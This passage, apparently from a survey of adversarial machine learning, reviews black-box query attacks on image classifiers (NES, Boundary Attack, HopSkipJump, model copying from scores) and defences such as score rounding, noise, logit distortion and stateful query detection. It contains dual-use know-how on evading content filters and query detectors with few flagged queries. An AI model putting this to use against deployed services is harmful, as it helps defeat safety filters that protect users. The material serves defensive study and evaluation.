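If 35 of the 50 noisy copies keep the label, the substitute score is 0.7. A single label changes abruptly at the boundary, but this score changes gradually, so NES can estimate its slope. This works only near the boundary, where the noise changes the label of some copies. Deep inside the "dog" region, all 50 copies agree and the slope is zero, but the shrinking limit keeps pushing the picture back towards the boundary. If a service returns several labels in order, the attack can also use the position of "dog" on the list.

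The label-only attack needs more queries mainly because it takes 50 queries to estimate each score. Each gradient estimate uses 50 scores, so each step takes 2,500 queries. Multiplying the median number of queries for the top-score attack by 50 gives about 2.5 million, close to the 2.7 million measured for the label-only attack, so the two attacks took about the same number of steps.

The noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.001, so this attack, like the NES attack, assumes a target that accepts unrounded pixel values.

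### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues tried the top-score attack on Google Cloud Vision, which gave a photograph of skiers the labels "skiing" and "ski", among others. The service was harder to attack than the ImageNet network because it had thousands of possible labels and published no list of them. It also returned scores for at most ten labels per picture, the number of labels varied, and the scores were neither probabilities nor logits.

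The attack started with a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like the skiers. The service's first label for the final picture was "dog", with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" with 87%. The attack worked without probabilities or a list of the classes.

The demonstration used a budget of 0.1, twice that of the ImageNet tests, and the reported result was a single picture with no query count. The service added a dog label to the altered picture and dropped the skiing label, but it still returned "snow" (84%), "winter" and "ice", which described much of the rest of the scene.

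### The Boundary Attack

If labels alone were nearly useless to an attacker, hiding the scores would be a cheap and effective defence. Even before the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had shown that labels are enough to find very small changes. Their Boundary Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It walks along the decision boundary at random and keeps only the steps that work:

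1. Start from a picture that already has a wrong label. For an untargeted attack this can be random noise, and for a targeted one it is a photograph of the chosen class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, at the same distance from the original picture. If the label becomes right again, undo the step.
3. Otherwise, move slightly closer to the original. Keep the move if the label is still wrong.
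4. Repeat until the attack can get no closer.

The attack sets its own step sizes. Over short distances the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those of white-box methods. On ResNet-50, its median squared change was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack and a tenth of FGSM's, but about a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box method. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image on average to find the smallest change it could, while DeepFool ran the network forwards about 7 times and backwards about 37 times. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries to find a change that is merely inconspicuous. In one targeted example,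 a picture that the network labelled "dalmatian" looked to a person like an ordinary cat after about 10,000 queries.

Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack against two Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack. Some pictures, such as those of the Shell and SAP logos, needed changes as small as those on ImageNet networks. Most needed much larger changes, and some results had slightly visible noise. The researchers selected the pictures themselves and gave no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how often.

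The strongest argument for label-only attacks in "Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks" (2018) is that they work against defensive distillation. This defence trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, then drops the division in use. The logits are then so large that the probabilities sit almost exactly at 0 or 1, and the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. FGSM failed completely against two such networks. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the label, still succeeded, though it needed changes about 8% larger (in L2 norm) than on an ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. Flattening the probabilities doesn't move the point at which the label changes, so a defence that only flattens or distorts the scores does nothing against this attack.

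### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, although a failed step also shows on which side of the boundary a point lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer to estimate the gradient. Each round of their attack has three stages:

1. **Find the boundary.** Run a binary search between the current picture, which has the wrong label, and the original.
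2. **Estimate the direction.** From the point found, send pictures shifted by a tiny amount in random directions and read the labels.
3. **Step away.** Move further into the wrong class along the estimated direction, and halve the step until the label stays wrong. The next binary search starts from there.

The estimate in the second stage is:

estimate = average of φ(x + δu) · u

Here u is a random direction of length one, δ is the size of the shift, and φ is +1 if the classifier mislabels the shifted picture and −1 if it doesn't. The formula resembles the one for NES, with φ in place of the score. To reduce noise, the attack subtracts the average of φ from each value before multiplying by u. The first round uses 100 directions, and later rounds use more.

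An attacker can get closer to the original input by first stepping away from the boundary, as the three-input classifier shows. The boundary point (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) is 0.141 from the original. If the attacker steps 0.141 from there along the correct gradient direction and then runs a binary search back towards the original, the search ends at about (0.415, 0.304, 0.082), which is 0.136 from the original. The shortest possible distance is 0.134, so one round removes about three quarters of the excess.

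Chen and colleagues prove that on the boundary the estimate points in the right direction on average as δ approaches zero. But a binary search always stops slightly to one side of the boundary, and if δ is too small to reach across, every label is the same and the estimate is useless. They therefore search very precisely so that δ can be small. For an L2 attack on a 224 by 224 pixel image, their settings imply about 26 queries per search and a δ equal to the distance to the original image divided by 150,528. At a distance of 10, this δ changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth. Ordinary image files can't store changes that small, so the published query counts may be too low for an attacker who can only upload such files.

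Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 network with 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median size of the change under the max norm after a given number of queries.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong class | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJump | Any wrong class | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Boundary Attack | Chosen class | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
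| HopSkipJump | Chosen class | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

The max norm puts the Boundary Attack at a disadvantage because it was designed for L2 distances. But HopSkipJump also made smaller changes under L2, where its median change in untargeted attacks after 20,000 queries was 0.84, compared with 2.71 for the Boundary Attack.

### How much of the gap remains

For untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump reduced the number of queries a label-only attack needs to a level many attackers could manage. After 1,000 queries, its median change to an image was 0.057. Square Attack, which uses scores, fooled a ResNet-50 network after 73 queries on average, with changes limited to 0.05. Scores clearly still reduced the number of queries by a factor of more than ten, although the two tests used different images and one figure is a median while the other is an average.

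Targeted attacks remained much harder. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median change was 0.091, nearly twice the 0.05 limit that the NES attack had met with a median of 11,550 queries. HopSkipJump should need far fewer than the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues used with labels alone, since *QEBA* describes it as substantially better than their attack. But Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries, so they didn't measure how many it would need to reach 0.05.

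Queries take time as well as money. Chen and colleagues note that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the median NES attack would take six and a half minutes, and the label-only attack of 2018 would take about 25 hours.

The gradient estimates are not the main cause of the remaining gap. *QEBA* proves that the square-root rule for random directions also holds for label-based estimates on the boundary, with the expected cosine multiplied by a constant between 0.64 and 1. The proof assumes very small shifts and directions at right angles to one another. Under these conditions, an estimate that uses only the sign of the slope in each direction has at least 64% of the expected cosine of one that uses the slope itself. The label-based estimate also takes one query per direction, whereas NES takes two.

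An attacker who sees only labels has to begin with a picture far from the original and use queries to return to the decision boundary after every step. An attacker with scores can begin at the original picture, stay within the allowed distance from it throughout, and learn from every query wherever the boundary is. Square Attack makes large changes and uses the scores to measure at once how much each one helped, whereas a label would show an effect only if the change crossed the boundary.

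Later label-only attacks saved queries on both the estimates and the searches. *QEBA* draws its directions from a smaller set of patterns, such as smooth waves or coarse images enlarged to full size. In its experiments, a set with a sixteenth of the dimensions could still reproduce half of the gradient's length. By the square-root rule, this doubles the expected cosine for the same number of queries. The paper also reports successful attacks on two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure.

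*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the binary searches that earlier methods used to measure the exact distance to the boundary along each direction they compared. It tries two directions at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better. Two queries can therefore replace two searches, but only when the chosen distance lies between the two boundary distances.

Zheng and colleagues benchmarked 29 query-based attacks, both score-based and label-only. On ResNet-50, the label-only attacks published between 2017 and 2022 became steadily more successful and needed fewer queries. Among these, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average query count in all four settings, targeted and untargeted, under both the L2 and the max norm. RayS was the best label-only attack based on random search.

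CISA takes approximate gradients from a substitute model and corrects them with the target's labels. MCG, the best score-based attack in the same benchmark, also relies on a substitute. A good substitute can therefore replace some of the information in a missing score, so hiding scores protects best against attackers without a good substitute. Zheng and colleagues also found that pictures far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack, with or without scores. Returning only labels increases the number of queries an attack needs, but it doesn't move the boundary, so each picture stays as close to it as before.

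### Queries that raise an alarm

All these comparisons count every query equally. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue that this is the wrong measure for a system that detects harmful content. If a filter flags an upload as indecent or as malware, the service may slow down or suspend the account, whereas an upload that passes attracts no attention. An attacker should therefore care most about the number of flagged queries.

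Existing label-only attacks make many flagged queries. HopSkipJump sends probes in random directions from the boundary, so about half of them land on the flagged side, including roughly 50 in the first round. In the Boundary Attack, about half of the sideways steps fail by design. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several such attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The new versions needed more queries in total, some only moderately more and others far more.

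In a binary search, an attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere between a permitted picture and a flagged one. A query at the midpoint gets flagged half the time. A query a fifth of the way from the permitted picture to the flagged one gets flagged only one time in five, but narrows the search less on average. Repeating this split instead of testing midpoints takes about 38% more queries on average to reach the same precision, but results in about 45% fewer flagged queries.

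Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) generalise this idea in *Rewriting the Budget*. Their attack uses a cautious binary search of this kind and also shifts the random probes towards the permitted side. It minimises a weighted total of the two kinds of query for a given ratio of weights, while Debenedetti and colleagues concentrated on the more heavily weighted kind alone.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even the improved, stealthy attacks send a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender. This is a good argument for monitoring accounts, but it assumes that the service can link the queries, which would be harder if the attacker spread them over many accounts.

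Scores still help an attacker when only flagged queries are counted, but by less than the total query counts suggest. A score-based attack that starts from the forbidden picture, as Square Attack does, is flagged on every query until it succeeds. Its 73 queries on ResNet-50 would trigger about 72 alarms, compared with several hundred for 1,000 queries of HopSkipJump. An attacker with scores could also start from a permitted picture, as in the top-score attack by Ilyas and colleagues, and use the scores to tell when the boundary is near. An attacker who sees only labels gets no such warning before a query is flagged.

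### Copying a model from its scores

Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can also use scores to copy some classifiers exactly, by solving equations. The log-odds of a logistic classifier are a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so each probability the service returns gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A classifier with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen queries determine them all.

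The three-input classifier takes four queries.

| Input sent | Probability returned | Log-odds | Unknown recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5000 | 0 | Bias: 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.8808 | 2 | First weight: 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | Second weight: −3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.7311 | 1 | Third weight: 1 |

Estimating a gradient takes new queries for every picture the attacker wants to alter. This attack needs only one set of queries to recover the weights, after which the attacker can calculate the exact FGSM step for any input. A logistic classifier that separates two kinds of MNIST digit has 784 inputs, so 785 queries would be enough. If the service returned only labels, the last three queries in the table would give only the signs of the weights.

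A deep network's equations aren't linear, so an attacker can't solve them this simply. The attacker can still train a copy of the network on the returned scores instead of the labels. The scores show the target's confidence in each class as well as its top class, so they provide more information for training the copy.

Proofpoint's Email Protection, a commercial email filter, had no public prediction service, but it wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, where anyone who collected messages could read them. The vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634 describes how an attacker could train a copy of the filter on those scores and use it to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate more favourably.

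Image services have often returned confidence scores because customers use them to set their own thresholds. In 2025 the image-labelling services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft all gave a score with each label. Consumer products tend to reveal less. In 2018 Google Photos labelled users' pictures without showing any scores, according to Ilyas and colleagues. Two products from the same company can therefore give different levels of access, and an attacker who sees only labels in one may be able to practise on another that returns scores.

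## Altering the returned scores as a defence, 2017 to 2026

Hiding a service's scores also withholds them from customers who need them, so since 2017 researchers have looked for ways to return scores that mislead attackers but remain useful to customers. Rounding, noise and deliberate distortion all work well against attacks designed for unaltered scores, but usually much less well once the attacker accounts for the changes.

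### Rounding

Bhagoji and colleagues rounded each probability to two decimal places and repeated their attacks. The iterated attacks had succeeded on nearly every image before the rounding, but succeeded on at most 28.0% after it. They kept the same attack settings, including probes of 0.01 on MNIST, so the result describes an attacker who has not adjusted to the rounding.

The three-input classifier shows what an adjustment can do. The table gives the rounded probability of the positive class after each probe.

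| Probe | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Lowered by 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Raised by 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Lowered by 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

With probes of 0.01, the slope for the third input appears to be zero, so the attacker does not change that input. The FGSM step then ends at (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), exactly on the decision boundary, where the logit is 0. With probes of 0.1, the attacker can again detect the signs of all three slopes and reaches (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), which changes the label. The larger probes take no extra queries, but they measure the slope less accurately where the loss curves.

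Rounding is a bigger obstacle when the classifier is very confident. Rounded to two decimal places, a two-class model's top score is 1.00 whenever the logit of the likelier class is above about 5.3, so a probe that leaves the logit above that level gives an attacker no more information than the label alone. Rounding also makes the scores less useful to customers, as Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge. A customer who wants to accept only predictions with at least 99.9% confidence can't do so with two decimal places.

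### Noise in the scores

A service can also add a small random number to each score. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, used noise drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the probabilities of two classes differ by δ, the chance that the noise reverses their order is:

Φ(−δ / (σ√2))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a standard normal distribution is below t. With σ = 0.01, the noise reverses a gap of 0.05 about once in 5,000 queries and a gap of 0.01 in 24% of them, so it makes predictions unreliable only when the scores are close.

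The noise distorts a finite-difference estimate much more, because the attacker divides the difference between two noisy scores by the size of the probe. For a two-sided estimate with probe size h, the typical error in the slope is σ / (h√2). The probability slopes of the three-input classifier are 0.470, −0.705 and 0.235. If σ is 0.001, an attacker who uses ZOO's probe size of 0.0001 gets a typical error of 7.1, ten times the steepest slope. With probes of 0.01, the typical error is 0.07, and the signs of all three estimated slopes are almost always right.

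In the experiments, noise with σ = 0.001 was enough to stop ZOO. The NES attack shifts every pixel at once, so its probes change the scores more than ZOO's do. On 100 ImageNet pictures, noise with σ = 0.01 reduced the success rate of NES from 100% to 73%, and noise with σ = 0.1 reduced it to 2%. Khan and colleagues report no loss of accuracy at σ = 0.01, but NES still succeeded on most pictures at that level.

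An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same picture several times and average the answers. Khan and colleagues let ZOO average up to 100 answers and doubled its number of steps, but its success rate did not improve. They concluded that averaging does not help a black-box attacker. However, averaging 100 answers reduces the error only tenfold, from 7.1 to 0.71 in the example above, which is still as large as the steepest slope. A probe 100 times as large would reduce the error a hundredfold without extra queries. The researchers did not test larger probes, so ZOO may have failed more because its probes were tiny than because the defence was strong.

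Taking logarithms of noisy probabilities also biases the attacker's estimate. The attacker can largely avoid this by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

### Noise in the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, added the noise to the picture before the network classified it. If the attacker probes along a direction u with step μ, the two answers come from

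x + μu + νv₁ and x + νv₂

where v₁ and v₂ are fresh random noise and ν is its strength. The attacker wants to measure the effect of μu, but the difference between the answers also includes the effect of the noise. What matters is therefore the ratio ν/μ. Qin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs, and this limit grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)². With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, it is more than 800 times the limit without noise.

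Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a higher upper limit on how long an attack takes does not force it to take longer, so a defender needs a lower limit.

The experiments suggest that the ratio of probe size to noise matters. When the attacker's probes and the defender's noise were both 0.01, NES succeeded on almost every CIFAR-10 image. But attackers can't enlarge their probes indefinitely, because large probes measure the slope less accurately. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

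With a fixed limit of 10,000 queries per picture, averaging the scores from ten repeats of each query reduced Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%, but raised that of NES slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because the repeats left NES with fewer steps. When the limit rose in proportion to the number of repeats, the NES failure rate fell to 69.1%, but a successful attack took about three times as many queries.

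More noise protects better but makes the network less accurate. To limit the loss of accuracy, Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on noisy pictures, which let them increase the noise level ν from 0.02 to 0.05. The table shows accuracy on ordinary pictures and the success rate of Square Attack. The attacker chose the best of several probe sizes and averaged up to ten answers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
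|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 98% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 88.4% | 73.0% | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 62.2% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50.1% | 61.6% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 27.0% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Noise of 0.02 alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three percentage points, and Square Attack still succeeded on nearly nine in ten images. Noise was more useful when combined with adversarial training, which had already made the networks harder to fool and less sensitive to the noise.

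### Slopes that point the wrong way

Averaging repeated scores does not help an attacker if the service always returns the same false score for the same picture. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) uses this idea in a defence called AAA. Most score-based attacks work by reducing the margin, which is the top class's lead over the runner-up. AAA leaves the label unchanged but adjusts the logits so that the reported margin often rises when the true margin falls.

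The linear version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the scale inside each one. For a true margin L, the service reports:

reported margin = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 is returned as 1 and a true margin of 4 is returned as 2. An attacker who makes progress by lowering the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the returned margin rise, and undoes the change.

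If the three-input classifier used this defence with τ = 1, it would still return a logit of 0.5 for the original input, but every slope around that input would have the wrong sign. The attacker would step to (0.6, 0.1, 0.2), where the true logit is 1.1, more than twice as far from the boundary as before.

An attacker who knows about the defence can simply walk the other way. Reviewers of the paper noticed this, according to Fu and colleagues, and the researchers added a second version based on a sine wave. Its reported margin is equivalent to:

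reported margin = L + 0.7τ · sin(2πL/τ)

As the true margin increases along this curve, the reported margin rises near the ends of each interval and falls in the middle. With τ = 6, an attacker who starts at a true margin of 5.5 and keeps lowering the reported margin gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3. An attacker who always raises the reported margin also gets stuck.

Two research groups countered the defence in the same way, by changing direction whenever the attack stalls. Starting from a true margin of 4.3, the attacker raises the reported margin until it peaks at a true margin of about 1.7, then lowers it until the label changes. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) call this the Pendulum attack in *Random Logit Scaling*. On a CIFAR-10 network defended by the sine version, it raised the success rate of Square Attack from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average successful attack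 needed 2,946 queries instead of 115, so the defence still slowed the attack.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet networks. On RegNet-Y, reversing direction reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version.

### Scores that jump

Reversing direction works against AAA because the reported margin changes smoothly, so the attacker can follow it up or down. The defence in "Dashed Line Defense" makes the reported margin jump between two lines instead. In the lowest interval, from 0 to τ, the lines are:

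upper line = hτ + (1 − h)L

lower line = hτ − hL

The main experiments used τ = 6 and h = 0.3. The service switches between the two lines each time the true margin moves by 0.12. The table compares the margins an attacker would see as the true margin falls.

| True margin | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 1.90 | 0.26 | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 4.53 |
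| 3.8 | 2.20 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | 2.30 | 0.89 | 4.39 |

Suppose the attacker has reached a true margin of 4.0 and reads 0.60. Every smaller margin in the interval gives a higher reading, so an attacker who tries to lower the reading gets stuck. An attacker who switches to raising the reading gets it to 4.53 at a true margin of 3.9, but reducing the true margin further lowers the reading again. The attacker can escape only by making a large jump in the true margin.

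Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. They ran the standard attack and three modified versions. One reversed direction when it stalled, another accepted half of the changes that looked worse, and the last used simulated annealing, which accepts fewer such changes as the attack goes on. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks.

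| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA, linear | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA, sine | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

Dashed Line Defense did best in this comparison, but the attacks were weak. Simulated annealing, the most damaging of the four against it, left the defended network with 60.9% accuracy. The same version of the attack left an undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1%, so the defended network's accuracy may be due more to the poor attack than to the strength of the defence.

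None of these attackers used the values of τ and h. Readings from the upper line are at least hτ above the bottom of the interval, and readings from the lower line are at most hτ above it. Each reading therefore corresponds to just one true margin, which an attacker who knew both constants could calculate. The defence depends on keeping the constants secret, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could work them out from the scores.

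Fu and colleagues also prove that the standard attack is very unlikely to succeed, however many queries it makes, if the true margin starts at τ or more and changes only slightly with each step. In the experiments, the standard attack still fooled the defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of the pictures, so these assumptions must often fail in practice.

The proof applies to a version of the defence that chooses between the lines at random. Fu and colleagues advise against using that version because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and keep the larger one. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when the lines are equally likely. The correct average is three, which is also the average number of coin tosses needed to see both sides.

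### Random rescaling

Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling, a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m before the softmax. This keeps the order of the classes, and therefore the label, the same, but changes the probabilities with every query. If an attacker queried the three-input classifier three times with the original input, and m was 0.5, 2 and 8, the returned scores would be 0.56, 0.73 and 0.98. A probe of 0.01 changes the true probability by less than 0.01, so these fluctuations hide its effect.

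When m was drawn uniformly from the range 0.5 to 10, Square Attack's success rate on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet fell from 100% to 59.6%. Widening the range to 0.5 to 1,000 lowered it to 48.5%. SignHunter's success rate fell further, from 100% to 24.5% with the narrower range and 21.4% with the wider one. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per picture.

The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but not the value of m, and it tests one countermeasure, averaging several answers for each picture. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 40.5% of the pictures without averaging and 55.5% when averaging ten answers per picture, with m at most 10. In a separate test that averaged 100 answers per picture, it succeeded on 74.1%, and on 73.2% when m could reach 1,000. Averaging therefore works against this defence too, but the attacker has to make many more queries.

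An attacker who reads at least three scores could remove the effect of m without averaging. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, "cat" leads "dog" by 1 and "fox" by 2. Rescaling multiplies both leads by m, so their ratio stays at one half. The ratio falls to zero as the logit for "dog" approaches the logit for "cat", so an attacker could try to reduce the ratio instead of the margin. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this. Very large values of m would offer some protection, because they make the lower probabilities too small for the service to report accurately.

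### Gradient confusion

AAA and Dashed Line Defense use only the scores, while the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also uses the network's parameters. For each query, it calculates how the logits depend on the pixels and searches for a set of probabilities whose slopes point as far as possible from the true gradient. It limits the total change to the probabilities to 0.5, and a final correction keeps the label the same. For ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time.

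With up to 1,000 queries per picture, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7%. The rate was 43.4% with the sine version of AAA and 47.3% with Random Logit Scaling. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded more often against the defence (33.8%) than against AAA (26.7%).

The paper attributes these results to the false direction given by the scores. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, this direction was on average 25 to 28 degrees from the true one, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. But the cosine of 28 degrees is 0.88, so an attacker who followed the false direction would still make most of the possible progress. NES succeeds against undefended networks with estimates more than 89 degrees off. Something else probably explains much of the protection, perhaps sudden jumps in the scores between similar pictures.

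The tests against informed attackers used methods designed for other defences. On the transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of the pictures when unmodified, 24.0% with averaging and 30.1% with the Pendulum method. Averaging could hardly have helped, because this defence always gives the same answer to the same query. An attack designed for gradient confusion might do much better, so the defence's resistance to an informed attacker remains unknown.

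Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion all preserve the label, so even a defence of this kind that stopped every score-based attack would still allow label-only attacks.

### The cost to honest users

Customers who use confidence scores need them to be calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues measured it for a ResNet-18 network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

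| Defence | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.7% |
| Noise added to the logits | 0.4 | 2.6% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 0.8 | 3.0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 3.4 | 4.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling, up to 10 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Random Logit Scaling, up to 1,000 | 0 | 4.5% |

The last figure is almost exactly the network's error rate of 4.47%, which is the calibration error it would have if it gave every answer a score of 100%. With factors of up to 1,000, most scores are close to 100%, so a customer learns little more from them than from the label. Dashtbani and colleagues recommend their defence mainly for services where the label matters more than the score. They warn that medical systems, for example, may rely on the score to decide which predictions to trust.

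AAA did better, with a calibration error of 2.2%. This is lower than with no defence because AAA corrects the network's confidence while misleading the attacker. The extra optimisation slows each answer, which could rule AAA out for a self-driving car.

The formula for Dashed Line Defense implies large confidence errors for individual pictures, although Fu and colleagues do not report its calibration. In a two-class model, true margins of 4.0 and 3.9 both mean 98% confidence, but the defence would report 65% for the first and 99% for the second. A customer who sends every prediction below 90% to a human reviewer would treat two almost identical pictures differently.

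Gradient confusion changed the probabilities more than any other defence compared in its paper. The absolute changes added up to an average of 0.58 per picture, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 average is above the method's own limit of 0.5, presumably because the method rescales the probabilities after the search. The defence takes about 15% more computing time per query, and it requires the network's parameters.

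### Watching for suspicious queries

A service can look for attacks in progress instead of altering its scores. A query-based attack usually sends many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such sequences. These detectors compare each new query with the stored ones, and if it is too similar to any of them, the service can reject the query or ban the account (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2023).

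Some early detectors had to know which queries came from the same user. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that compares queries across all users. It reduces each picture to a short set of fingerprints that are quick to compare, and flags a query if enough of its fingerprints match those of an earlier query. In tests with five attacks, it detected more than 90% of queries from every attack except the Boundary Attack. The only earlier detector in the comparison caught less than 2%. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks" credits Blacklight with reducing the success rates of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

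Those attacks were not designed to avoid detection. The paper in which Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed their own detector had already described a way to disguise related queries. Later researchers also evaded Blacklight. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) describes a method that uses information from the detector's rejections to adjust existing attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack.

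A stricter detector would catch more of these attacks but would also wrongly flag more customers. Frames from a security camera, for example, can look as similar to one another as an attacker's queries. Qin and colleagues also point out that if attackers leave long gaps between their queries, the service has to store and search a long history.

Monitoring can still strengthen the other defences. Attackers mainly counter noise and random rescaling by sending the same picture many times and averaging the scores, and these repeated queries are the easiest pattern to detect. None of the 2026 papers on altered scores tested its defence together with a detector.

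### Official advice

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, recommends making outputs less detailed, for example by returning fewer results or less precise numbers. It also recommends limiting how many queries each user can make and how quickly. Rounding scores and showing only the top ones both follow this advice, and are easy to introduce where customers don't need exact scores.

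NIST is more cautious in its 2025 taxonomy. It discusses query limits and the detection of suspicious queries mainly as protection against copying a model, and warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around them. For adversarial examples, it favours defences that make the classifier harder to fool. It names three: adversarial training; randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input; and formal verification, which tries to prove that no permitted change alters the label. NIST warns that all three either reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs or require more computation.
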